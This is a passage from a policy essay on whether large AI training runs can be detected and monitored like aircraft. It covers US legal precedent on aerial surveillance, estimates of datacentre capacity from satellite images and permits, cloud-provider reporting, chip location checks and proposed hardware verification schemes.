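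The commerce power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun was not an economic activity. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that Congress could not use this power to make people buy health insurance. Neither limit would help a company that has chosen to pay for a large training run. Setting a high compute threshold has a legal advantage, because a rule that covered any use of a computer might be more vulnerable to challenge.

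The main legal differences between the sky and a datacentre concern who controls the space and who may enter it:

| | High in the navigable airspace | Just above a farm | Inside a private datacentre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the United States have sovereignty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a private owner keep others out? | No | Partly, as far as the owner needs the air to use the land | Yes |
| Does the public have a right to pass through? | Yes | Only where aircraft need the air to take off or land | No |
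| Can Congress regulate commerce there? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The argument's first premise is therefore wrong, because the government's authority to monitor flights doesn't come from the sky being a shared public space. Congress could regulate training runs under the same power it uses for aircraft, but it would have to pass a law, since the FAA's statute covers only aviation. However, the Constitution gives owners more protection against searches on private land, and they may be entitled to payment if the government takes their property.

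### What the open sky does contribute

Monitoring aircraft is easier in practice because the airspace is public. Landowners cannot close the sky above a certain height, so radar can follow an aircraft over farmland without any farmer's permission. A photographer can also fly over a building whose owner would not let them in. But a datacentre's owner can lock the door, and outsiders can then see the site only from the road or the air.

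Shared airspace also needs someone to decide who goes first. Two crews may want the same altitude at the same moment, and both have a right to be there. On private land the owner could decide, but the sky has no such owner, so Congress gave the job to the FAA. This is why controllers give pilots instructions as well as watching them. Training runs in separate datacentres do not get in each other's way like this. AI companies do compete for chips and electricity, but suppliers and power companies already decide who gets those.

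The FAA can also make access to airspace conditional on carrying equipment, such as transponders and ADS-B. Congress can attach conditions like these to an activity wherever it happens, not only in public places such as city streets, where cars can be required to carry number plates. The Air Commerce Act made it unlawful to fly an unregistered aircraft in interstate commerce, and a law could similarly forbid training runs above a certain size unless the developer registers them. In 2008, Congress required American freight railways to equip many main lines with systems that track trains and can stop them automatically, even though the railways own most of their tracks.

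People who ignore the condition are harder to catch in AI training than in aviation. An aircraft without a working transponder may still appear on primary radar when it enters controlled airspace, but a company can train an unregistered model without passing through any place that officials monitor.

### Why openness matters for privacy

Someone who accepts all this could still defend a narrower version of the objection. Even if the government does not own the sky, people who fly in it do so in public and can hardly complain when officials notice them. A company that trains a model in a private datacentre has not exposed itself in this way.

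The best support for this reply comes from *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a drone case decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned the FAA's Remote ID rule, which requires most drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds to broadcast a serial number and their position while flying. New drones must also broadcast the position of the control station, which usually shows where the pilot is. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a smartphone with the right app. The FAA compared Remote ID to a digital licence plate.

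Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot and drone shop owner, argued that the Remote ID rule for drones amounted to constant warrantless surveillance, in violation of the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule, reasoning that people almost always fly drones in public and that a pilot has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone in the open air. The court compared drones to cars on public streets, according to the legal summary *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule*.

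The rule does not apply to a drone flown entirely indoors, underground or inside an enclosure such as a net. A training run seems much more like a drone inside a warehouse than one over a park. If the court's reasoning depends on the drone being out in the open, it does little to justify requiring a similar broadcast from inside a datacentre.

This is a good reply, and it shows that the public setting can matter to the Fourth Amendment even though it is not the source of Congress's authority. But in *Brennan* it mattered whether others could see the drone, not who owned the air. The FAA's rule also generally applies to a pilot who flies a drone ten feet above their own lawn, in air that *Causby* treats as part of the landowner's property.

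The decision also has limits that would matter for AI. The D.C. Circuit noted that the FAA did not plan to collect or keep the broadcasts routinely, and that the rule did not make owners' names and contact details public. The court left open whether officials could use the signals to follow a pilot continuously or to reveal that the pilot was at home. A system that recorded for months what a company's chips were doing would be closer to these undecided cases than to displaying a licence plate.

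The indoor exemption does not show that the Constitution forbids monitoring inside buildings. The court did not have to decide that question. The FAA had little reason to raise it, because a drone inside a warehouse cannot hit an airliner. A government would have more reason to monitor AI training inside a datacentre, because the resulting model can cause harm far outside the building.

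## What can be learned about a datacentre from outside?

Anyone can use satellite images and local permit records to estimate how much electricity a large AI datacentre can use for computing, and from that roughly how many chips it holds. This evidence gives almost no information about what the chips are doing. Officials are fairly free to gather it under US law, since they may photograph an industrial site from the air without a warrant.

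### The photographs of Dow Chemical's plant

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). Dow made chemicals on a 2,000-acre site in Midland, Michigan, where much of the equipment stood outdoors so that leaking fumes would not build up. The company protected the site with a fence, motion detectors and closed-circuit television, and tracked down pilots who made suspicious passes overhead. It did not cover the equipment because a roof over only one of the open-air plants would have cost about $15 million.

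In early 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected two power plants on Dow's site with the company's consent. It then asked to come back and take photographs, and Dow refused. The EPA hired a commercial photographer rather than apply for a warrant. The photographer flew over the site at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet and took about 75 pictures with a mapping camera that cost more than $22,000. Under magnification, power lines half an inch thick were visible against the snow. Dow learned of the flight several weeks later and sued.

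Dow argued that its fenced site deserved the same protection as the yard around a home. The Court disagreed, five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the open areas of the plant were more like an open field, which anyone lawfully in the air may look at. Photographing them was therefore not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and the EPA did not need a warrant.

All nine justices agreed that the EPA also did not need specific permission from Congress to use a method of observation open to the public. If Congress put an agency in charge of AI training, the agency could rely on the same reasoning.

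Dow pointed out that trade secret law might have stopped a competitor from taking the same pictures. The Court thought this irrelevant because the EPA wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. If the government had used the photographs to compete, Dow might have had a claim for a taking.

But Burger also wrote that Dow could reasonably expect privacy inside its covered buildings, and that a device that recorded confidential discussions through the walls would raise "far more serious questions". The government conceded that it might need a warrant to use "highly sophisticated surveillance equipment not generally available to the public", and the Court gave satellites as an example.

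Satellite images are now easy to buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Justice Lewis Powell had warned in his dissent that a test based on the type of equipment would let privacy decay as technology advanced.

The Congressional Research Service's *Satellite Surveillance* noted in 2011 that the Supreme Court had never decided whether satellite imagery counts as a search, and the question still seems to be open. A regulator would have a strong case if it used images anyone can buy, but a weaker one if it used spy satellites, and it might then also face political opposition. In 2007, the Bush administration planned an office to share satellite intelligence with domestic agencies, including the police. Members of Congress objected on civil liberties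 grounds and restricted its funding, and the Obama administration cancelled it in 2009.

### Backyards and heat cameras

On the same day as *Dow Chemical*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), which concerned a home. Police in Santa Clara had a tip that someone was growing marijuana in a backyard behind two fences, the inner one ten feet high. Two officers flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet, recognised the plants and used what they saw to get a warrant. The Court held, again by five to four, that this was not a search, because any member of the public flying over could have seen the same thing.

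The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). In January 1992, federal agents in a car outside Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, scanned the house with a thermal imager. The garage roof and one wall were unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana indoors. The image helped the agents get a warrant, and they found more than 100 plants.

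The Court ruled five to four that the scan was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that officials conduct a search when they use a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. He distinguished *Dow Chemical* because an industrial complex does not have the "sanctity of the home".

These cases suggest that officials may freely observe the parts of a datacentre that stand outdoors, such as its cooling equipment, generators and power lines. Measuring the heat from the cooling equipment is probably also lawful without a warrant. Taking a thermal image of the walls that showed which rooms were busy is less clearly lawful, because it would reveal something about the inside of a covered building. But officials could argue that thermal cameras are now in general public use. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*,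 a news investigation, used a thermal camera on a drone in January 2026 to show which gas turbines were running at a power plant for an AI datacentre.

An instrument that revealed the chips' workload by picking up their stray signals would be harder to defend. It would resemble the listening device that worried Burger, since the workload may be a trade secret. The Court's newest major surveillance ruling, *United States v. Chatrie* (June 2026), gives little guidance here because it concerned police access to phone users' location data (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

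### How Epoch AI sizes a datacentre

The research group Epoch AI publishes a database of large AI datacentres based mainly on outside evidence. Its *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and measure the sites. Most leads come from news reports, company announcements and social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had datacentres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

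They tell an AI datacentre from a warehouse or factory by looking for three features together:

- cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top;
- backup generators in rows beside the building;
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid.

Cooling equipment is the most useful of these for estimating size, because almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure features such as the number and width of the fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

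IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that together the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. Calculating from the water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

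Permits also help where images are unclear. Datacentres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators, the owner and the planned buildings. If a company reveals how many chips it has installed, Epoch can calculate IT power more reliably from the chips. Epoch compared six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

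The method can produce large errors if the researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in the Memphis area, as the largest AI datacentre in operation, with about 946 MW of IT power. By November it had fallen to second place, behind an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Amazon site at about 1,037 MW, more than the average electricity demand of the city of San Diego.

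Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW, so the order of the top two sites is uncertain. According to *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, Epoch ranks New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis, another research firm, ranks it fourth.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use because they show little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images do not show the chips but thinks broad estimates of capacity are still valuable. Epoch's results support the Federation's view if a regulator needs to know only roughly how large a site is.

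### From megawatts to the largest possible run

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kW, counting its share of the server and network, so the site can run about 70,000 of them. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% of that. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. The largest run the site could complete in that time is therefore:

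70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

Newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI converts them into the number of H100s that would give the same performance. Its *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Horinger site in China at 81,000 H100 equivalents, and its *AI data centers* puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 would then have about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, each needing only about 0.8 kW.

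The number format also matters. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, but Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout, although this may be harder to achieve with 8-bit numbers.

| | 100 MW of H100s | 100 MW of chips like those at Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 (946 MW) |
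|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 70,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |
| Largest 90-day run, 16-bit | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Largest 90-day run, 8-bit | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP, 16-bit | 4 days | 2.5 days | 6 hours |

These figures show what a site could do if its owner used every chip for one run, but not whether any run took place. The site may have been half empty, or its chips may have been used for the 90 days to answer customers' requests, which is hard to distinguish from training even with better access. Similarly, someone could estimate from an airport's size how many flights it could handle in a day without knowing whether any took off.

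The ceiling also applies only to that site. A developer can link several datacentres to train one model, so an inspector who wanted to limit the developer's largest run would have to find all of them.

The size of a site also doesn't reveal who is using it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, but Anthropic as its user. The building would look much the same from above whichever company was training there. Even an observer who knew the developer and the exact training FLOP would know only as much about the resulting model as they could infer from its compute.

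### Electricity and company records

The agents who investigated Kyllo had his utility bills as well as the thermal image. Electricity use is an even better clue to a datacentre. Running 100 MW of computers continuously for 90 days takes 216,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 80,000 American homes use in the same period. A grid company usually has to plan for a customer of this size years ahead and build or extend a substation.

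Some information about a datacentre's power supply becomes public. In July 2024, the Memphis utility labelled two substations at Colossus 1 on a satellite image, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so an observer could infer another 150 MW of capacity. The Federation of American Scientists found that this inference matched the utility's announcement.

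Meter readings would be even more useful than satellite images, because they record how much electricity a site actually uses, while the images show only how much it could use. A site that drew almost no electricity for three months could not have hosted a large training run in that time. But normally only the utility and its customer have the readings, unless the government obtains them or requires the operator to report its energy use.

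Companies also reveal a good deal themselves. Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report. Tax agreements with local governments can describe planned buildings. Listed companies' financial filings show how much they spend on equipment and leases, though often not at which site.

Satellite images can reveal errors in company announcements. In April 2025, Khazna, a datacentre developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new datacentre in Ajman were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed that parts of the foundations were missing, and the steelwork still looked unfinished in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but anyone relying on the announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

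### How owners can avoid notice

Developers often buy land and apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. In 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a datacentre developer called Sharka LLC, and at first declined to name the company behind it, which was Google. A shell company like this can keep the owner's name out of local records, but the building is still visible.

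A datacentre with its own power station may draw little or nothing from the grid, so the local utility has no record of its full demand. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the companies planning the largest AI campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power. They may only want electricity sooner than the grid can supply it, but generating it on site still makes their demand harder to measure from outside.

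Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*, a statement from an environmental group opposed to the project, says that xAI, now SpaceXAI, installed 27 turbines there without permits. Together they could generate up to 495 MW, but a search limited to air quality permits would have missed them. State regulators maintained that the turbines did not need permits because they were on trailers, although the EPA had just repeated its position that such turbines need them.

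On-site power can keep a datacentre out of a utility's records, but the turbines can make it easier to see from the air. Floodlight used a drone and found 15 running. The year before, campaigners had released thermal images of more than 30 turbines operating without permits at Colossus 1. The county later permitted 15, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

Hiding the cooling equipment is more effective. Amazon's standard datacentre design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not currently cover this design, which Epoch expects to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

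Owners can also make datacentres harder to identify by keeping them small, since smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings and have no distinctive features. Epoch looks mainly for sites that will have at least about 100 MW of IT power, and estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

A small site can complete a large run. On the assumptions in the worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s and 45 MW, or about 26 MW with chips like those at Colossus 2. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Anthropic's proposed rules, takes about 3,200 H100s and less than 5 MW. An observer who watched every site in Epoch's database could still miss a run of that size.

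## Why is a training run hidden inside a datacentre, and could chips be made to report it?

Outsiders cannot see a training run because neither the calculation nor its result has to leave the building. Engineers could make AI chips report some facts about their work. Location checks for chips are already coming into use, but nobody has yet built a device that would prove to an outsider how much compute went into a model.

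### Why a run is hard to see

A training run uses electricity and produces heat, but it gives off no signal like an aircraft's radar echo. Most of the data it moves passes between chips in the same building. Even a finished model with a trillion two-byte numbers takes up only 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

The closest thing to an outward signal of a training run is the datacentre's power use. In most large runs the chips work in step, each processing its share of the text and then waiting while they all exchange results. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that, when they trained the Llama 3 models, tens of thousands of chips pausing or resuming together could change the datacentre's power use by tens of megawatts in an instant. Such swings strain the grid, so operators try to smooth them, for example with batteries or by giving waiting chips pointless arithmetic to do. This also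 removes one of the few clues an outsider might have had.

Even someone who could watch the chips' activity would have trouble telling what job they were doing. In both training and inference, a chip spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Later stages of training also include inference, because the model writes out many attempts at each problem before the software adjusts it to favour the attempts that worked. Scientists use AI chips too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control the chips, notes that electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations.

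It can also be hard to say what counts as one run. A flight has one take-off and one landing, but a training run can stop and restart many times. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Developers restart from a saved copy of the model, which they can also move to another site for the next stage of training or use to make several versions.

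Developers can also transfer abilities from one model to another through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" above a regulator's compute threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that falls below the threshold. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute. An official who wanted to know what went into a model would therefore have to trace the earlier models it was derived from, as well as monitor the chips.

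The developer can see all this. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research machines and can stop them quickly. Regulators and the public do not have this access, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations that have begun, by agreement, to examine its safety work from inside the company.

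### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which therefore already know something about the training run. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed using these providers as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. Providers would secure their machines, keep records, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. A US executive order issued shortly before the paper, and since revoked, was meant to give them part of this role.

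Providers already collect much of the information for billing and to catch fraud. They know what type of chip a customer rents, how many and for how long, how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much data they send. They do not normally see the customer's code or data. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not verify a workload in detail without looking at the code or the data.

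The bill alone can still set an upper limit on a run. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 7 million chip-hours

A provider could keep a running total of the computing each customer uses and give a warning as it approached a legal threshold, without opening the customer's files. Janet Egan and Heim have proposed a system like this. But the total would include every kind of work, not only training. A developer that leases a whole datacentre for several years may also pay the same amount whether the chips are training a model, answering requests or sitting idle.

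Traffic and power data can help a provider tell which jobs are AI training. Ansari reports that software trained on records from an MIT computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Even so, most of its alerts could be false if AI training is rare. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 of the training jobs, but also 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five in six alerts would be false. A provider could avoid most of these false alerts by ignoring small jobs, since few customers rent thousands of chips at once. Customers who disguise their work are a bigger problem, because nobody has systematically tested the software against them.

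The United Nations brief describes an arrangement similar to filing a flight plan. A developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the provider would verify that notification before releasing the chips. This would be a useful check on developers that rent chips, but it would miss those that have their own datacentres or rent in a country without the rule.

Some providers compete with their customers. Google and Amazon rent chips to Anthropic, and both develop their own models. Anthropic has good reason to keep its code from them, even if it would show the same code to a trusted inspector.

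### Why developers resist being seen

Being visible does not protect developers as a transponder protects pilots, and it may give away information that is very valuable to others. A rival could use the size of a run to estimate how capable the next model would be, and the start date would help it guess when the model was coming. Details of the training data and methods would help it build a similar one. Spies might want to know which building held the model's files.

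The United Nations brief calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff", and warns that even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. The warning is more convincing for some facts than others. Anyone can find a gigawatt datacentre on a satellite image, and its owner has often announced it. The training recipe, however, is secret. A confidential report that a company had completed one run of more than 10^26 FLOP in the past three months would reveal much less than letting an inspector read its code.

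A bare total is the least burdensome report for the developer but also the least convincing, because the regulator has to trust whoever calculated it. Checking the calculation means looking at the things the developer most wants to protect. Many technical proposals are attempts to solve this by having a machine check the calculation and give the inspector only the result. Some recent chips offer a version of this called confidential computing, in which two parties agree on a program, each supplies private data, and neither sees anything but the result. It suits a test of a finished model better than a training run. Ansari found that the version on the H100 did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, which include every frontier run.

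Owners may accept some monitoring because it helps them run their machines. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers check how their chips are performing at different sites, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The same data can indicate which country a chip is in. The tool's usefulness to owners is a little like that of the free weather reports that come with an ADS-B receiver, but it gives them no reason to tell a regulator what the chips are training.

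### Three possible transponders

No proposed device would reveal as much about a training run as a transponder and ADS-B reveal about a flight. Each of the main proposals would provide different information, and they are at very different stages of development. The ratings in the table are from Ansari.

| | Location check by signal delay | Stored snapshots and partial re-running | Power and network monitors |
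|---|---|---|---|
| What it would prove | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Which training run produced the numbers found on a chip | How much energy the chips used and how much data they exchanged |
| What it would reveal | The chip's rough location | Training data, code and copies of the model, at least to the machine doing the check | The site's pattern of activity |
| Readiness in 2026 | Near-term, if done in software | Needs research and development | Power: usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |

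### Checking location by signal delay

A location check works rather like radar that sends a signal to an aircraft's transponder and receives a reply. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. Light is slower in optical fibre, so the true limit is nearer 400 km. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make a reply arrive sooner, only later. A late reply proves very little, because the network may just have been busy.

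IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which made the case for signal timing, found it less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. It estimated that a software version would cost under $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers around the world. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compared signal timing with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained the results in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Of the methods they reviewed, only signal timing and physical inspection were secure and accurate enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more smuggled chips per dollar than timing did. Feldgoise added that timing still has serious limitations.

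One limitation of a location check is that it locates a chip's key rather than the chip itself. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. A more basic limitation is that a chip's location doesn't reveal its workload. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's cloud customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

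A register of every chip's location would still fill one gap in satellite monitoring. It would make it hard to overlook a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse, which are easy to miss from above.

The US government's interest in location checks comes from smuggling. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but by one estimate in Tavenner, smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether anyone had diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and let it choose among methods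 including signal timing and on-site audits.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, along with two other chip-security bills. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed including a group of chip bills in the defence bill, but it did not name the bills.

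Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the committee's text calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move the chips first. Nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion. For monitoring American training runs, the bill has a larger gap, because it covers only chips that go abroad and would not require a chip in a Texas datacentre to report anything.

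In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment, but its later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November it said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and used signal delay to help check their locations.

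### Storing snapshots and re-running part of the training

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to check what chips had been doing. It is closer to a flight recorder than a transponder, because inspectors would examine the evidence afterwards. It has five steps:

1. From time to time, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. It stores a hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot that works as a fingerprint.
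2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks some chips at random and reads their hashes.
4. The developer shows which run each hash came from.
5. The inspector starts from one of the saved copies, repeats a short stretch of the training and checks that the result closely matches the next copy.

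The inspector does not need to examine every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 3,200 of them, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If each of those chips has stored at least one hash from the secret run, the chance that a random sample of 71 chips misses them all is:

(1 − 0.032)^71 ≈ 0.10

So checking 71 chips gives the inspector a 90% chance of finding the run. Checking the developer's record takes more computation. If a tenth of the record is false, the inspector has to repeat 22 randomly chosen stretches of training to have a 90% chance of hitting a false one. If the record is divided into 1,000 stretches, those 22 make up 2.2% of the original training. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating them would take 3,200 H100s about 20 days.

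This method would prove much more than a location check, but it would also expose the developer's most valuable secrets. Cryptographers use zero-knowledge proofs in such cases to show that a statement is true without revealing why. Shavit judged these proofs too slow for calculations of this size and suggested instead that both sides agree on neutral computers for the re-running. For agreements between countries, the United Nations brief similarly suggests datacentres that the parties build and guard together.

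The scheme's main weakness is that it needs a complete list of chips, since an inspector cannot sample a chip that nobody has declared. It also requires that the owner cannot alter the software that stores the hashes. And chips do not always round numbers in the same way, so repeating a stretch of training can give a slightly different result. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, which might allow a dishonest developer to pass off a false record. Shavit left the design of an efficient and provably secure version to future work, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed such methods as early-stage.

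### Watching power and network traffic

An inspector could learn something from the outside of the chips without changing them. The United Nations brief describes power meters and network monitors that technicians could add to existing machines. They would measure each chip's energy use and its exchanges with other chips, send the readings to the inspector, and show whether anyone had tampered with them. (Whether the government would have to pay an owner for making it install them is a separate legal question.)

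The readings could help distinguish training from inference. When thousands of chips train one model, they exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, day and night. Chips that answer customers' requests usually work in much smaller groups, and their activity rises and falls with demand. But this evidence is only circumstantial, because the monitors cannot show what the chips are calculating. An owner could add fake traffic or change the timing of real work. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

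Small runs could also be hard to distinguish from ordinary electricity use. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day. That is an average of 150 kW, or roughly what a hundred H100s and their servers need.

A regulator could go further and limit the connections, allowing fast links within small groups of chips but only slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer requests, but they would struggle to train a large model together. One proposal would cap the traffic leaving a group at 1 gigabyte a second. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative, and thinks restrictions on external wiring could come sooner.

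A chip that counted its own operations would come closer to a transponder. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to interfere with them. Chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure version, according to one estimate in Ansari, and it would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. Even if they had started in December 2026, regulators would wait until at least mid-2032. The experts consulted for the United Nations brief disagreed about whether such hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

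A regulator dealing with American companies may not need hardware that good. Ansari expects a company trying to avoid a rule to look mostly for software flaws, which existing security features can make harder to exploit. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues that the equipment need not be impossible to defeat, as long as it makes cheating expensive and ensures that cheating leaves evidence.

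### Could a developer avoid all this by using many sites?

Most of these methods work best when a run takes place in one large building, but developers have been finding ways to spread training across several sites. Ordinarily the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. Volunteers and companies on several continents trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way, combining results only once every 38 minutes. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections.

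A developer could also split a training run among cloud providers so that none of them saw enough to report. Money launderers do something similar when they split a large deposit into several small ones. A RAND study calculated that BLOOM's training, which it put at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been broken into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could hide a run of 10^26 FLOP by splitting it into eleven pieces.

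The political scientist Milton Mueller argues, in Ansari's summary, that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computers everywhere, which is unrealistic. Ansari takes this argument seriously and thinks large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

There are several good replies. One is that the known examples are small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and used about a trillion tokens:

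6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's proposed rules. Ansari quotes researchers who say it is unclear whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. But the gap may well be closing, and a regulator should not count on it lasting.

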